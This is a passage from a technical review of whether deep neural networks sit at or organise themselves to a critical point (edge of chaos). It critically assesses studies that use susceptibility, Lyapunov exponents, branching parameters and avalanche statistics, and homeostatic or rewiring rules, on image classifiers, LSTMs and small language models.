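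### Susceptibility, biases and training

The susceptibility that Ghavasieh and colleagues use to predict learning is the rate at which the steady signal strength $\sqrt q$ changes with the weight variance. For small signals in a tanh network,

$$q = \sigma_w^2(q - 2q^2) + \sigma_b^2.$$

Without biases, $q$ is zero up to a weight variance of one and then equals $\tfrac12(1 - 1/\sigma_w^2)$. Its square root rises from zero with infinite slope, so the susceptibility diverges there. Biases keep the signal from vanishing and smooth this sharp onset, as dropout does at the edge of chaos. Solving the equation with small biases gives a finite peak in the susceptibility near $\sigma_w^2 = 1 + 1.6\,\sigma_b$, with a height proportional to $1/\sqrt{\sigma_b}$.

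The susceptibility peak and the edge of chaos coincide only when there are no biases. As the bias variance grows, both move above a weight variance of one, but the edge of chaos moves faster. At a bias variance of 0.0001, the susceptibility peaks at a weight variance of about 1.017, whereas the edge of chaos is at about 1.085.

Ghavasieh and colleagues trained tanh networks 300 layers deep and 300 units wide on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy on the training images after ten passes through subsets of the data. As the bias variance increased, the range of weight variances that allowed learning shifted upwards and narrowed. At a bias variance of 0.0063, the networks did not learn MNIST at all. The position of the susceptibility peak had a correlation of 98% with the start of the trainable range on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10. The logarithm of the peak's height had a correlation of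 83% with the width of that range on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10.

A network that constantly receives input is not exactly at a critical point, but it can be in a region where its response is large. This behaviour is called quasi-critical, a term borrowed from models of the brain. Strong inputs have a similar effect to biases because both push units into the flat parts of tanh. When the input strength rose from 0.1 to 1 and then 1.7, the weight variance that gave the best power laws rose from 1.005 to 1.025 and then 1.05, and the peak in susceptibility fell.

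The high correlations for position are weaker evidence than they look, because the edge of chaos also moves to larger weight variances as the biases grow. Its position might correlate just as strongly, but Ghavasieh and colleagues do not report that figure. The failure to learn at larger biases is stronger evidence, because the edge of chaos still exists there but the susceptibility peak is low. However, all the networks in this comparison were trained at the same learning rate for only ten passes, so slow learning is hard to distinguish from failure to learn. In a further experiment without biases, some failing networks still performed poorly after as many as 200 passes, but the two theories put the critical point in the same place in that case.

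Another explanation does not rely on susceptibility. Tamai and colleagues studied the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output for another. In infinitely wide networks with a small learning rate, the kernel stays fixed throughout training and determines what the network learns. On the critical line, its value for two different inputs depends on $\kappa L$, the compression rate $\kappa$ multiplied by the number of layers $L$.

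If $\kappa L$ is too small, the kernel has almost the same value for every pair of inputs. A step that improves the answer for one image then changes the answers for all the others by the same amount, and training is slow. If $\kappa L$ is large, $\rho$ follows $1/(\kappa l)$, and each later layer $l$ multiplies the contributions of earlier ones by about $1 - 2/l$. By the last layer, the contribution of layer $l$ has shrunk by a factor of $(l/L)^2$, which averages one third over all layers. The kernel for any two different inputs is therefore a third of its value for identical ones, no matter how similar the two inputs are. Training then has nearly the same effect on every new input, so the network cannot generalise.

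The conclusion that tuning to the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient rests on this calculation, which is for infinitely wide networks rather than trained ones. It allows a broad range of $\kappa L$. Caesar estimates a more specific limit on $\kappa L$, near two. For 300 layers, $\kappa$ must then be below about 0.007, which on the edge of chaos corresponds to a bias variance of only about 0.0003. One would therefore expect compression alone to cause trouble at the larger biases where Ghavasieh and colleagues found it.

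Varying depth could help distinguish the two explanations. If compression is responsible, shallower networks on the edge should tolerate larger biases, whereas the steady-state susceptibility does not depend on depth. Ghavasieh and colleagues found that the trainable region narrowed when they increased depth from 200 to 500 layers. But the ordinary depth scale also predicts narrowing, so a decisive experiment would have to follow the edge of chaos itself at several depths and tune the learning rate at each point.

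## Whether trained networks stay near the critical point

Nearly all the measurements so far come from networks with random weights, whereas most of the power laws that need explaining appear during or after training. Calling a trained network critical can mean that it started at the critical point, that it stayed there throughout training, or that it was there when training ended, and each claim needs separate evidence. An engineer can start a network at the critical point by choosing the variance of its initial weights. The network stays there only if training barely changes its dynamics or corrects any drift. A network could also end up near the critical point after starting far away, which would come closest to self-organised criticality.

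### Measuring the distance from criticality

The formula for $\chi_1$ assumes independent random weights, so it no longer applies after training. Researchers instead have to send inputs through the trained network and measure its response. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, did this for more trained networks than anyone else discussed here. One of their two measures, the branching parameter, is the mean absolute value of the network's outputs divided by that of its inputs, and its distance from one is the distance from criticality.

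The other measure is the largest Lyapunov exponent. It starts from the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a plain network with $L$ layers this is the product

$$J = D^L W^L \cdots D^2 W^2 D^1 W^1,$$

where $D^l$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes $\phi'$ of the units in layer $l$. The largest singular value of $J$, written $\Lambda$, is the factor by which the network stretches a small perturbation in its most sensitive direction. The exponent is the average rate per layer,

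$$\lambda = \frac{1}{L}\ln\Lambda.$$

If a 50-layer network stretches a perturbation by a factor of 100, for example, $\lambda$ is 0.092.

Vock and Meisel first tried these measures on untrained tanh networks with 1,000 layers of 25 to 1,600 units. As they scaled up the weights, signals went from dying out to growing, and the exponent crossed zero. The dynamic range, the span of input strengths that produce distinguishable outputs, peaked near the crossing. The critical weight size fell with width $N$ roughly as $N^{-0.55}$, which they interpret as a finite-size effect. Most of this decrease occurs because they do not divide the weight variance by the width, so the weights have to shrink as $N^{-0.5}$ to keep the signal constant.

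The exponent describes the most sensitive direction, while $\chi_1$ describes a typical one, and the two can disagree. Take a linear network with very wide layers and a weight variance of exactly one, so that a typical perturbation neither grows nor shrinks. Random-matrix theory gives

$$\Lambda^2 = \frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}.$$

With 10 layers, $\Lambda$ is 5.3 and the exponent $\lambda$ is 0.17. With 100 layers, $\Lambda$ is 16.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.03. A network exactly at the edge of chaos can therefore have a positive exponent, which falls as the network gets deeper, so a small positive value is not enough to show that a network is supercritical.

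Both measures also depend on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by ten doesn't change the ranking of the classes or the accuracy, but multiplies the branching parameter and $\Lambda$ by ten. So anything in training that changes the size of the outputs will move a network towards or away from "criticality" on these measures, whether or not it affects accuracy.

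### Eighty image classifiers

The 80 networks came from TorchVision, a public library of pretrained image models. They included convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, all trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes using ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training images.

All the networks had a positive exponent. Over about a decade, accuracy rose with the year (a rank correlation of 0.72), while the exponent (−0.46) and the distance of the branching parameter from one (−0.37) both fell by more than a factor of ten. Networks closer to criticality were more accurate, and accuracy correlated more strongly with closeness to criticality than with the number of parameters or modules.

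Vock and Meisel then fitted mixed-effects models, regressions that give each of 21 architecture families its own baseline accuracy. They tried all 15 combinations of four predictors: the two criticality measures, the number of parameters and the number of modules. The size measures alone explained 7 to 20% of the variance in accuracy, and the criticality measures alone 32 to 50%. All four together explained just over 60% and also scored best on two standard criteria that penalise extra predictors. Adding the family baselines brought the explained variance above 87%.

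These are substantial associations, but many things about image classifiers changed over the same decade. If accuracy and the exponent were related only through the year, their reported correlations with the year would still imply a correlation of about $0.72 \times (-0.46) = -0.33$ between them. None of the 15 models includes the year as a predictor. The 80 networks are also not independent, because networks in the same family share most of their design. A correlation of −0.37 has a p-value of 0.0006 with 80 independent networks, but about 0.1 with 21.

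Normalisation is an obvious common cause of easier training and near-zero Lyapunov exponents. When it scales down a vector that has grown, it also shrinks any perturbation of that vector, which counteracts the perturbation's growth. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied networks that apply the same attention layer repeatedly, mainly to solve Sudoku puzzles. Exponents clustered around zero in the networks with normalisation, and only those networks reached high accuracy. The most accurate had a largest exponent of about 0.1. A designer who adds normalisation to make training easier may therefore also get a near-zero exponent without aiming for one.

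Skip connections could have a similar effect. In the residual tanh networks that Yang and Schoenholz analysed, gradients grow only as the exponential of the square root of the depth $L$, so the logarithm of the growth divided by $L$ falls as $1/\sqrt{L}$, whatever the weight variance. The family baselines in the regressions remove some of this confounding, since networks in a family usually share their normalisation and skip connections, but they cannot remove the effects of differences within a family, such as depth.

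Dividing by depth can make a deeper network look closer to criticality even when it is just as sensitive to its inputs. If two networks both stretch perturbations by a factor of 100, but one has 20 modules and the other has 400, their exponents are 0.23 and 0.012, so the deeper network looks 20 times closer to criticality. Since designers often make networks deeper to improve accuracy, this effect could by itself produce the correlation that Vock and Meisel found.

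They saw this problem and repeated the comparison with $\Lambda$ itself, without dividing by the number of modules. Networks with smaller $\Lambda$ were again significantly more accurate, so division by depth is not the whole explanation. But the undivided value is even less specific to criticality, because a small $\Lambda$ means that the output changes little when the image changes slightly, which could help a classifier for reasons unrelated to any phase transition. Because all 80 networks lie on the same side of zero, we cannot tell from these data whether accuracy peaks at the critical point or lower sensitivity helps in general.

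### Changing the training while keeping the architecture

Comparing different weights for the same architecture avoids several of these problems because depth, normalisation and skip connections stay the same. For some networks, TorchVision offers one set of weights that reproduces the original results and another from an improved training recipe released in October 2021. The new recipe raised accuracy by a median of 2.81 percentage points. The median change in $\Lambda$ was −0.27 ($p = 0.00004$), and the branching parameter moved closer to one by a median of 0.10 ($p = 0.02$).

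This is better evidence than the historical trend, and it does not depend on dividing by depth. However, the changes in $\Lambda$ had an interquartile range of 17.7, more than 60 times the median. A recipe also changes many things at once. Modern recipes commonly combine longer training and heavier image distortion with label smoothing, which discourages overconfident outputs. Label smoothing tends to shrink the outputs, which lowers both measures. Lower sensitivity could therefore be a side effect of the methods that improved accuracy.

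To intervene directly, Vock and Meisel added a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,(\lambda_{\text{target}} - \lambda)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained a tanh network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 units on MNIST, using four common initialisations. Without the penalty, the network was supercritical throughout training in every case. With it, the exponent stayed close to zero and test accuracy rose significantly for all four. Of the targets −0.2, 0 and 0.2, zero gave the best results, provided that the penalty was not too strong.

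Results were worse on both sides of zero, which is much more specific than a correlation and is the study's best evidence that zero matters. The range was narrow, though. With three layers of weights, the three targets correspond to stretching factors of about 0.55, 1 and 1.8. Such a shallow network also doesn't need a large depth scale, which is the main theoretical benefit of the edge of chaos. The penalty may simply act as a regulariser that keeps the function smooth without making it flat. The benefit also seems to depend on how the network is held at zero. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, found that plain gradient descent drifted into the supercritical regime yet gave the best accuracy, while a local rule that corrected the drift reduced accuracy.

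### Continual learning and model collapse

Networks trained on one task after another can gradually lose the ability to learn. Vock and Meisel tested this with a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two ImageNet classes. Each class had 600 training images and 100 test images at a resolution of 32 × 32, and the network trained for 250 epochs (passes through the data) on each task. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy declined over the sequence and the exponent rose well above zero.

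Continual backpropagation, an existing remedy, re-initialises a small fraction of the least useful units during training. Vock and Meisel varied this fraction from $3 \times 10^{-9}$ to $3 \times 10^{-3}$. Re-initialising more units preserved more accuracy and kept the exponent closer to zero. The penalty on the exponent gave the same improvement without re-initialising any units, and accuracy plotted against the exponent fell on a single curve for both methods. The penalty reduced accuracy only when it was very strong, and then only slightly.

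They conclude that distance from criticality controls accuracy in this setting. The shared curve supports this because the two remedies work so differently. But both probably limit how large the weights grow, and large weights can hinder learning by pushing units into the flat parts of their activation functions. An experiment that changed the exponent while holding the size of the weights fixed would distinguish between the two explanations.

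The other failure they studied was model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on data generated by earlier models. They used a variational autoencoder, which compresses each MNIST image into 20 numbers and reconstructs it from them. The first generation learned from real images, and each later one from images its predecessor had generated. After 40 generations without the penalty, a classifier trained on the images reached only 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten digits. It reached 94.7% with the penalty.

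The exponent began slightly above zero, approached zero around generations 15 to 25, and turned abruptly negative after generation 25, when the images lost all their variety. Image quality had already been declining as the exponent approached zero, so getting closer to the critical point did not mean that the model was improving. The negative exponent also follows almost directly from the collapse, because a decoder that produces the same image for every input has a Jacobian of zero, and the logarithm of a number close to zero is strongly negative.

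The penalty prevents this outcome by forcing the output to keep responding to the input. It may be a useful remedy, but its success does not show that a phase transition causes model collapse, because a penalty on any sharp loss of sensitivity might work as well. The experiment would support criticality more strongly if the collapse followed a predicted scaling law in networks of different sizes.

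### Why training moves a network

There is good reason to expect training to move a network away from the critical point, because an ideal critical point has no characteristic distance, while a task makes some distances matter more than others. A digit classifier should ignore differences between two handwritten sevens and amplify the often smaller differences between a seven and a one. It therefore needs to contract differences in some directions and stretch them in others, on scales set by the data. An average rate of stretching does not capture this variation, and the largest singular value describes only the direction stretched most.

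Larger outputs also lower the usual classification loss, even when the answer is already correct. With two classes, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the lead of the correct class over the other. Raising $z$ from 5 to 10 lowers the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights, which tends to raise $\Lambda$. This would explain why networks trained without a penalty are so often supercritical on the measures above.

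A network can avoid this drift if training barely changes it. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) analysed such a case in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, letting the width go to infinity before the depth so that the neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training. They proved that the kernel of a very deep network initialised at the critical point becomes proportional to the correlations between its outputs for different inputs. Initialisation thus determines both which inputs the network can still distinguish at its last layer and how it learns.

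"Learning at criticality" in this sense means training a network that starts at criticality. The network stays critical during training only because the theory holds its kernel fixed. Networks of finite width can learn new features, which changes the kernel. Caesar's theory of finite networks also covers only initialisation, and Caesar notes that training changes the weights. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* asked in 2023 why a network would remain near the edge of chaos as it evolves, and *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) still lists measurements before and after training as future work.

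Combette and colleagues also found that the exponent is not exactly zero at their critical point. The singular values of each layer's Jacobian are close to one, yet the Jacobian of the whole network shrinks as a power of depth. For tanh without biases, this happens because the mean squared signal falls as $1/(2l)$, so layer $l$ multiplies a squared perturbation by about $1 - 1/l$, and the product over $L$ layers is proportional to $1/L$. They showed that this decay remains when the weights are random rotations. The exponent therefore approaches zero only in the limit of infinite depth, so exactly zero is an imperfect target for a real network.

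In an older experiment, described in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained a tanh network with a single hidden layer of 784 units on Fashion-MNIST. They calculated its phase from the mean and variance of the hidden weights, with the edge of chaos where the variance multiplied by the width equals one. This scaled variance started at 0.25, in the ordered phase, and rose linearly with the number of epochs, at a rate proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size. Test loss was lowest near the edge and rose as the network moved into the chaotic phase.

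Gradient descent alone did not stop at the edge here, but Zhang and colleagues made it stop there by adding weight decay, which shrinks all the weights by a small fraction at each step. A decay strength of 0.00009 left the network at the edge and gave the highest test accuracy. They had to choose that strength, so stopping at the edge still required tuning.

The edge in this experiment is also somewhat artificial. It separates order from chaos for a layer applied repeatedly to its own output, but the trained network uses the layer only once. The formula also treats the weights as random, which they no longer are after training. The lowest test loss may mark the point where overfitting began. Training networks from several initial weight variances would show whether the test loss always reaches its minimum near the edge.

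### Power-law avalanches in one small recurrent network

Recurrent networks apply the same weights repeatedly, so they are a more natural place to look for branching dynamics. Ren and Feng trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to judge whether film reviews were positive. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a hidden state. They used hidden states of 8 to 128 units, trained 28 networks of each size on 35,000 reviews, and tested them on another 15,000. Most networks reached their best test accuracy, about 87%, by epoch 30.

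Ren and Feng counted a unit as active when its value was more than a set number of standard deviations from its average over the review. They defined avalanches as Beggs and Plenz had for cortex, but used steps instead of time bins and activations instead of voltage deflections.

In networks with 16 to 128 units, avalanche sizes departed from a power law both early in training and at epoch 30. In the smallest networks, with eight units, their distribution decayed exponentially early in training and followed a power law with an exponential cut-off at epoch 30. The exponent of that power law changed substantially as the threshold rose from 1 to 2 standard deviations, whereas in a critical branching process it should stay at 3/2.

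The branching parameter, estimated from correlations over up to 10 steps, suggests that even the smallest networks were subcritical. It rose during training to about 0.9 in networks with eight units and was lower in larger ones. An analysis without a threshold gave similar results.

These results fit the claim that training can eventually bring some small networks closer to criticality, but not that good performance requires it, because the larger networks reached similar accuracy while staying further away. The effect of size is also a problem, because the power law should extend further in larger systems at a real critical point, but here it disappeared when the number of units doubled from 8 to 16.

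The LSTMs also lack the sandpile's slow driving, because a new token arrives at every step, whether or not the previous disturbance has died away. An apparently long avalanche may just reflect a passage of text that keeps many units active.

Ren and Feng's own explanation, that each review has its own branching parameter $m$, does not require the network as a whole to be critical. They assume that $m$ always stays below some maximum $m_c < 1$. For a single review, avalanche sizes follow $S^{-3/2}$ up to a cut-off proportional to $1/(1-m)^2$. Let the density of reviews near the maximum vary as $\varepsilon^{\eta-1}$, where $\varepsilon = m_c - m$. Averaging over reviews gives

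$$P(S) \propto S^{-3/2}\int_0^\infty \varepsilon^{\eta-1}\exp\!\left[-\frac{S(\delta+\varepsilon)^2}{C}\right]d\varepsilon,$$

with $\delta = 1 - m_c$ and $C$ a constant. Ren and Feng derive an exponent of $3/2 + \eta$ from this integral. However, their approximation drops the $\varepsilon^2$ term, which is valid only for sizes beyond the cut-off. Below the cut-off one can neglect $\delta$ instead, and substituting $\varepsilon = u\sqrt{C/S}$ gives $3/2 + \eta/2$. Either result would explain why the measured exponents tend to exceed 3/2.

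The same $\eta$ describes how activity correlations decay over long intervals, so the explanation links two measurements in a way that can be tested. It requires some reviews to bring the network close to criticality. The cut-off is 100 times larger with $m_c = 0.99$ than with $m_c = 0.9$. Grouping the reviews by their estimated branching parameter would test this directly, because the power law should disappear within each group whose parameter is well below one.

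### The few measurements on language models

Few measurements of this kind have been made on trained language models, and the models are small. The most direct are in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), which used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Farid measured the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the first layer to the last, at eleven checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter model and six of the 160-million-parameter model. Each measurement was averaged over eight prompts of 16 tokens each.

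| Model | Layers | Exponent at the start | Exponent after training | Exponent × layers, start | Exponent × layers, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 0.87 | 1.11 to 1.18 | 5.2 | 6.7 to 7.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 5.4 | 7.0 |

Both models' exponents were positive at the start and rose during training. In the smaller model, the exponent settled by step 4,000 of 143,000 and stayed well above zero.

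The last two columns show how much division by depth can matter. The total stretching after training is almost the same in both models, a factor of roughly 1,000, but the larger model's exponent is half the smaller one's, so the larger model looks much closer to criticality.

Farid also measured how strongly each layer stretches perturbations beyond the growth of the signal itself. During training, the average rate per layer rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger. The total across the network rose much less, because the direction that one layer stretches most became less aligned with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Averages over single layers can therefore differ greatly from whole-network measurements of how training affects stability.

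A positive exponent in these models does not prove chaos. It describes the most sensitive direction over only 6 or 12 layers, and the whole-network figure includes the signal's growth as successive blocks add to it. Farid adds that the pattern may not hold at larger scales. But the measurements do not support the idea that training drives language models to the critical point.

Looped models come closer to the critical point. Tomihari and Karakida report Lyapunov exponents in a language-modelling task similar to those of their Sudoku networks, the best of which had exponents of about 0.1. At that rate, a perturbation grows about fivefold over the 16 loops used in training. Their networks leave out several standard parts of a transformer, including positional encoding and the fully connected blocks, so these values may not hold for ordinary language models.

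Other studies use the same terms for different quantities. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) examines what happens when a model's output is fed back in as its next input. The paper's exponent describes growth from one pass through the model to the next, not from layer to layer, so a model could be chaotic in one sense and stable in the other.

*PLDR-LLMs Reason At Self-Organized Criticality* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that certain language models reach a near-critical state in pretraining and reason better in that state. The models described as near-critical used maximum learning rates between 0.0008 and 0.0012, with matching warm-up periods, and had almost identical loss curves. A model with a lower maximum rate, 0.0006, departed from those curves and reached a much lower loss. The paper classes it as subcritical and attributes the lower loss to overfitting.

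Similar loss curves can have many causes, so they are weak evidence of a shared critical state. If the classification is right, the model further from criticality also did better at the task it was trained on. Since the outcome depended on the learning rate and warm-up that the engineer chose, the behaviour looks more like tuning than self-organisation.

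## Learning rules that might drive a network to a critical point

A network can end up near a critical point without having organised itself there. Self-organisation requires feedback, in which some signal inside the network differs between the two sides of the critical point and the network responds by moving its own control parameter back towards that point. In the sandpile, sand falling off the edges provides this feedback.

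Let $K$ be the control parameter, such as the average number of connections per unit, and let $A(K)$ be an activity that rises with $K$ and that each unit can measure for itself. A simple feedback is

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \epsilon\,[A^* - A(K)],$$

where $A^*$ is a target and $\epsilon$ is small, so that the activity settles long before the connections change much. $K$ rises when activity is below the target, falls when it is above, and comes to rest where $A(K) = A^*$.

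Whether this is the critical value $K_c$ depends on the shape of $A$. If $A$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $K_c$, any target in between leads to $K_c$ without tuning. If $A$ rises smoothly through the transition, each target leads to a different $K$, and someone has to choose the target that gives $K_c$.

### Rewiring by activity

The simplest example is a rewiring rule in Bornholdt and Rohlf's *Topological Evolution of Dynamical Networks* (2000). Each of $N$ nodes is in state +1 or −1. It receives links of weight +1 or −1 from a few other nodes, and its next state is the sign of the sum of their weighted states. The control parameter is the average number of incoming links per node, and its critical value in a large network is 2. Most nodes freeze in one state when the average is below 2, but when it is above 2, many keep switching and the time before the whole pattern repeats grows exponentially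 with $N$.

The rule works as follows:

1. Start from random states and update all the nodes together until the pattern repeats, or for at most 1,000 updates.
2. Pick a node at random. If it stayed in one state throughout the repeating pattern, give it a new incoming link from a random node. If it switched at least once, remove one of its incoming links.
3. Reverse the sign of one randomly chosen link, then go back to step 1.

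The third step adds noise, and the rule works much the same without it. Networks of 1,024 nodes moved to an average of 2.55 links per node, whether they started with 1.5 or 3. The distance from the critical value of 2 shrank as the number of nodes $N$ grew, roughly as $12.4\,N^{-0.47}$. By that formula, a network would need about 28,000 nodes to come within 0.1 of the critical value.

Bornholdt and Rohlf explain this with the fraction $C$ of frozen nodes. A randomly chosen node gains a link with probability $C$ and loses one with probability $1 - C$, so the average number of links stops drifting when half the nodes are frozen. In random networks they found

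$$C(K) \approx \tfrac12\left\{1 - \tanh[a(K - K_0)]\right\},$$

where $K_0$ approaches 2 and the steepness $a$ grows as $0.14\,N^{0.41}$. In an infinite network, $C$ therefore drops from one to zero in a single step, which is the case where the target does not matter. Suppose the balance lay at 90% frozen instead of half. By these fits, $K$ would settle lower by 0.46 at 1,024 nodes, but by only 0.03 at a million.

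No node has direct access to the average number of links. But according to *Modeling complex systems with adaptive networks* (2013), the activity in effect explores the whole network, which makes information about its structure available at every node.

The original rule needs an outside program to restart the network and detect when its pattern repeats. Landmann, Baumgarten and Bornholdt (2020), in *Self-organized criticality in neural networks from activity-based rewiring*, removed that requirement. Their nodes are on or off, switch on occasionally through noise, and keep a running average of their own activity, typically over 1,000 steps. A node that was always off gains an activating link, one that was always on gains an inhibiting link, and one that switched loses a link. Networks reached a similar state, with a branching parameter of about 1.1, whether they started with no links or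 too many. The averaging period doesn't have to be chosen precisely, but it must be short enough that noise alone does not switch on most of the nodes within that period. At the noise level in their main runs, the limit is about 15,000 steps.

Activity in these networks never dies out, so Landmann and colleagues could not count ordinary avalanches without choosing a threshold. Instead, they copied a network of 2,000 nodes, flipped one node in the copy, and counted the nodes that differed at each step until the two networks matched again. From 75,000 such avalanches they obtained exponents of 1.61 for size and 2.05 for duration. The scaling relation predicts $\gamma = 1.72 \pm 0.07$ from these exponents, and the measured value was 1.76. The avalanche shapes collapsed onto one curve, and the power law for sizes extended further in larger networks. The scaling held only for durations up to about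 $\sqrt N$, or 45 steps. Even so, the study found several signs of a critical point in a system with a feedback, which is rare in this field.

### Synaptic depression

Feedback can also act on connection strength. *Dynamical Synapses Causing Self-Organized Criticality in Neural Networks* (Levina, Herrmann and Geisel, 2007) describes a network in which every neuron connects to every other, and each spike uses up a fraction $u$ of the transmitter in the neuron's synapses. The transmitter then recovers slowly towards a maximum set by a parameter $\alpha$. In a large network with fixed synapses, synaptic strength $s$ acts as the branching parameter, so the critical strength is one. Stronger synapses produce longer avalanches, which make neurons fire more often and leave the synapses less time to recover.

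If neurons fire at intervals of $\Delta$ and synapses recover over a time $\tau$, the average strength is

$$s = \alpha\,\frac{1 - x}{1 - (1-u)x}, \qquad x = e^{-\Delta/\tau}.$$

Setting $s = 1$ gives $x = (\alpha - 1)/(\alpha - 1 + u)$, which has a solution for every $\alpha$ above one. With $u = 0.2$, doubling $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 3 makes the neurons fire about 3.5 times as often while $s$ stays at one. The higher firing rate offsets the increase in $\alpha$, so an infinitely large network is critical for any $\alpha$ of at least one. In a network of only 300 neurons, however, avalanches were subcritical for $\alpha$ below 1.3, close to a power law around 1.4 and supercritical above 1.6. The critical range widened as the network grew.

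### A homeostatic rule for deep networks

None of these models learns a task. In an August 2026 paper, Vock and Meisel adapted the rewiring idea to layered networks that can learn one. Their rule is homeostatic, meaning that it pushes each unit's activity toward a set level. They define a unit's activity as the standard deviation of its output over a batch of images, so a unit that gives the same output for every image has zero activity. The threshold $T$ is the average activity of the input pixels.

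After each batch of 32 MNIST images, the rule compares the activity of half of the units with the threshold $T$. If a unit's activity is below $T$, the rule picks 1% of the unit's incoming weights at random and increases the magnitude of each by 0.001. If the activity is above $T$, it decreases the magnitudes by 0.001 instead. Over one pass through the 60,000 training images, a given weight changes about nine times.

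Vock and Meisel first ran the rule without training, on tanh networks with nine hidden layers of 1,600 units. They scaled the starting weights over an eightfold range. Each hidden layer multiplied the mean square of a small signal by about 0.11 at the weakest setting and 7 at the strongest. Within 20 passes, networks from both sides of the transition approached the same average weight, a branching parameter of one, and a Lyapunov exponent of zero. This convergence is direct evidence of a restoring feedback in a deep network.

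However, part of the result follows from the choice of threshold. The rule pushes every unit's activity towards that of the inputs, which directly pushes the branching parameter towards one. The Lyapunov exponent is a more independent check, because constant activity does not by itself imply an exponent of zero. For example, in a very wide tanh network without biases, a steady mean squared signal of 0.57 requires a weight variance of 1.93, at which $\chi_1$ is 1.10. A smaller signal would put the network closer to the edge of chaos.

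Activity thus varies smoothly with the weights here, whereas the frozen fraction in Bornholdt and Rohlf's networks drops abruptly. The threshold should matter, and repeating the experiment with several thresholds would show how much. Vock and Meisel did not measure avalanches, so it is unknown whether the rule produces power laws.

### The conflict with gradient descent

To combine the rule with learning, Vock and Meisel followed every step of gradient descent with a step of the rule, using nine hidden layers of 1,000 units. Gradient descent alone drove the exponent increasingly far above zero. They tried five step sizes for the rule, from 0.00001 to 0.001. Larger steps held the exponent closer to zero, and sufficiently large ones kept it near zero throughout training. But accuracy on the MNIST test images fell as the step size increased, and gradient descent without the rule was the most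 accurate.

(The paper gives a range of −0.005 to 0.005 for the starting weights, which would shrink the mean squared signal about 90-fold per layer. A range ten times wider would put the network close to the edge of chaos, and would fit the reported drift "away from criticality" much better.)

Vock and Meisel explain the loss of accuracy by comparing the directions of the two updates. If $u$ is the change that gradient descent makes to all the weights and $v$ is the change that the rule makes, their alignment is the cosine

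$$\frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}.$$

The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Two unrelated updates to the nearly nine million weights in this network would have a cosine within about a thousandth of zero. The measured cosine was low and negative, and it became more negative as the rule's steps grew.

A negative cosine means that each update partly undoes the other. This would be expected if gradient descent lowers the loss by enlarging the outputs while the rule shrinks the weights of active units. When the exponent stops changing, the two updates must roughly cancel in the directions that affect it. The rule also picks weights at random, so it is as likely to weaken a useful connection as a useless one.

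By contrast, Vock and Meisel's earlier penalty on the exponent raised accuracy. Gradient descent can reduce a penalty in whichever way harms task performance least. A local rule cannot do this because it has no information about task performance. For now, the best-tested feedback for deep networks interferes with the training it accompanies. Vock and Meisel suggest feeding a signal about task performance into the rule, but they have not yet tried it.

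### The argument from fast units and slow weights

Others claim that gradient training reaches a critical state without any added rule. Katsnelson, Vanchurin and Westerhout make this argument most explicitly in *Self-organized criticality in neural networks* (2021). Their argument relies on the units' values changing with every input while the weights change slowly.

Let $y$ be the deviation of a unit's value from its average and $\delta$ the deviation of a weight. Near an extremum of the loss, Katsnelson and colleagues write

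$$H = \tfrac12(\lambda + g\delta^2)\,y^2 + \tfrac12\mu\,\delta^2.$$

The important term is $g\delta^2y^2$, which multiplies the two squared deviations. They assume that the units fluctuate as if in thermal equilibrium, with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta H}$. Integrating over $y$ leaves a factor of $1/\sqrt{\lambda + g\delta^2}$, so the free energy is

$$F = \frac{1}{2\beta}\ln(\lambda + g\delta^2) + \tfrac12\mu\,\delta^2$$

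plus a constant. A further assumption is that the weights have probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha F}$, where $\alpha$ is another constant. This gives

$$p(\delta) \propto (\lambda + g\delta^2)^{-\alpha/2\beta}\; e^{-\alpha\mu\delta^2/2}.$$

For intermediate deviations, the first factor dominates and $p$ falls as the power law $\delta^{-\alpha/\beta}$. For large deviations, the second factor dominates and the tail is Gaussian.

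The derivation does not involve a critical point in the sense used here, because no control parameter has to reach a special value. Any positive $g$ and $\mu$ can give the power law if the intermediate range is wide enough. The exponent is the ratio of two constants that the theory leaves free, so it does not belong to a universality class. The assumption of thermal equilibrium is also doubtful for a feed-forward network, in which the input and the weights determine every unit's value exactly.

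To test the prediction, Katsnelson and colleagues trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 700 and 476 units on MNIST for about 3,000 passes, using one image per step. They followed a few randomly chosen weights for another 200 passes. The distribution of changes in a weight had a peak at very small values, a stretch that looked straight on log-log axes, and a Gaussian tail. When they froze the weights, the distributions of a few units' outputs across the images had two peaks. They interpret this as evidence that $\lambda$ is negative, but the two peaks could also arise because the units respond to some digits and not others.

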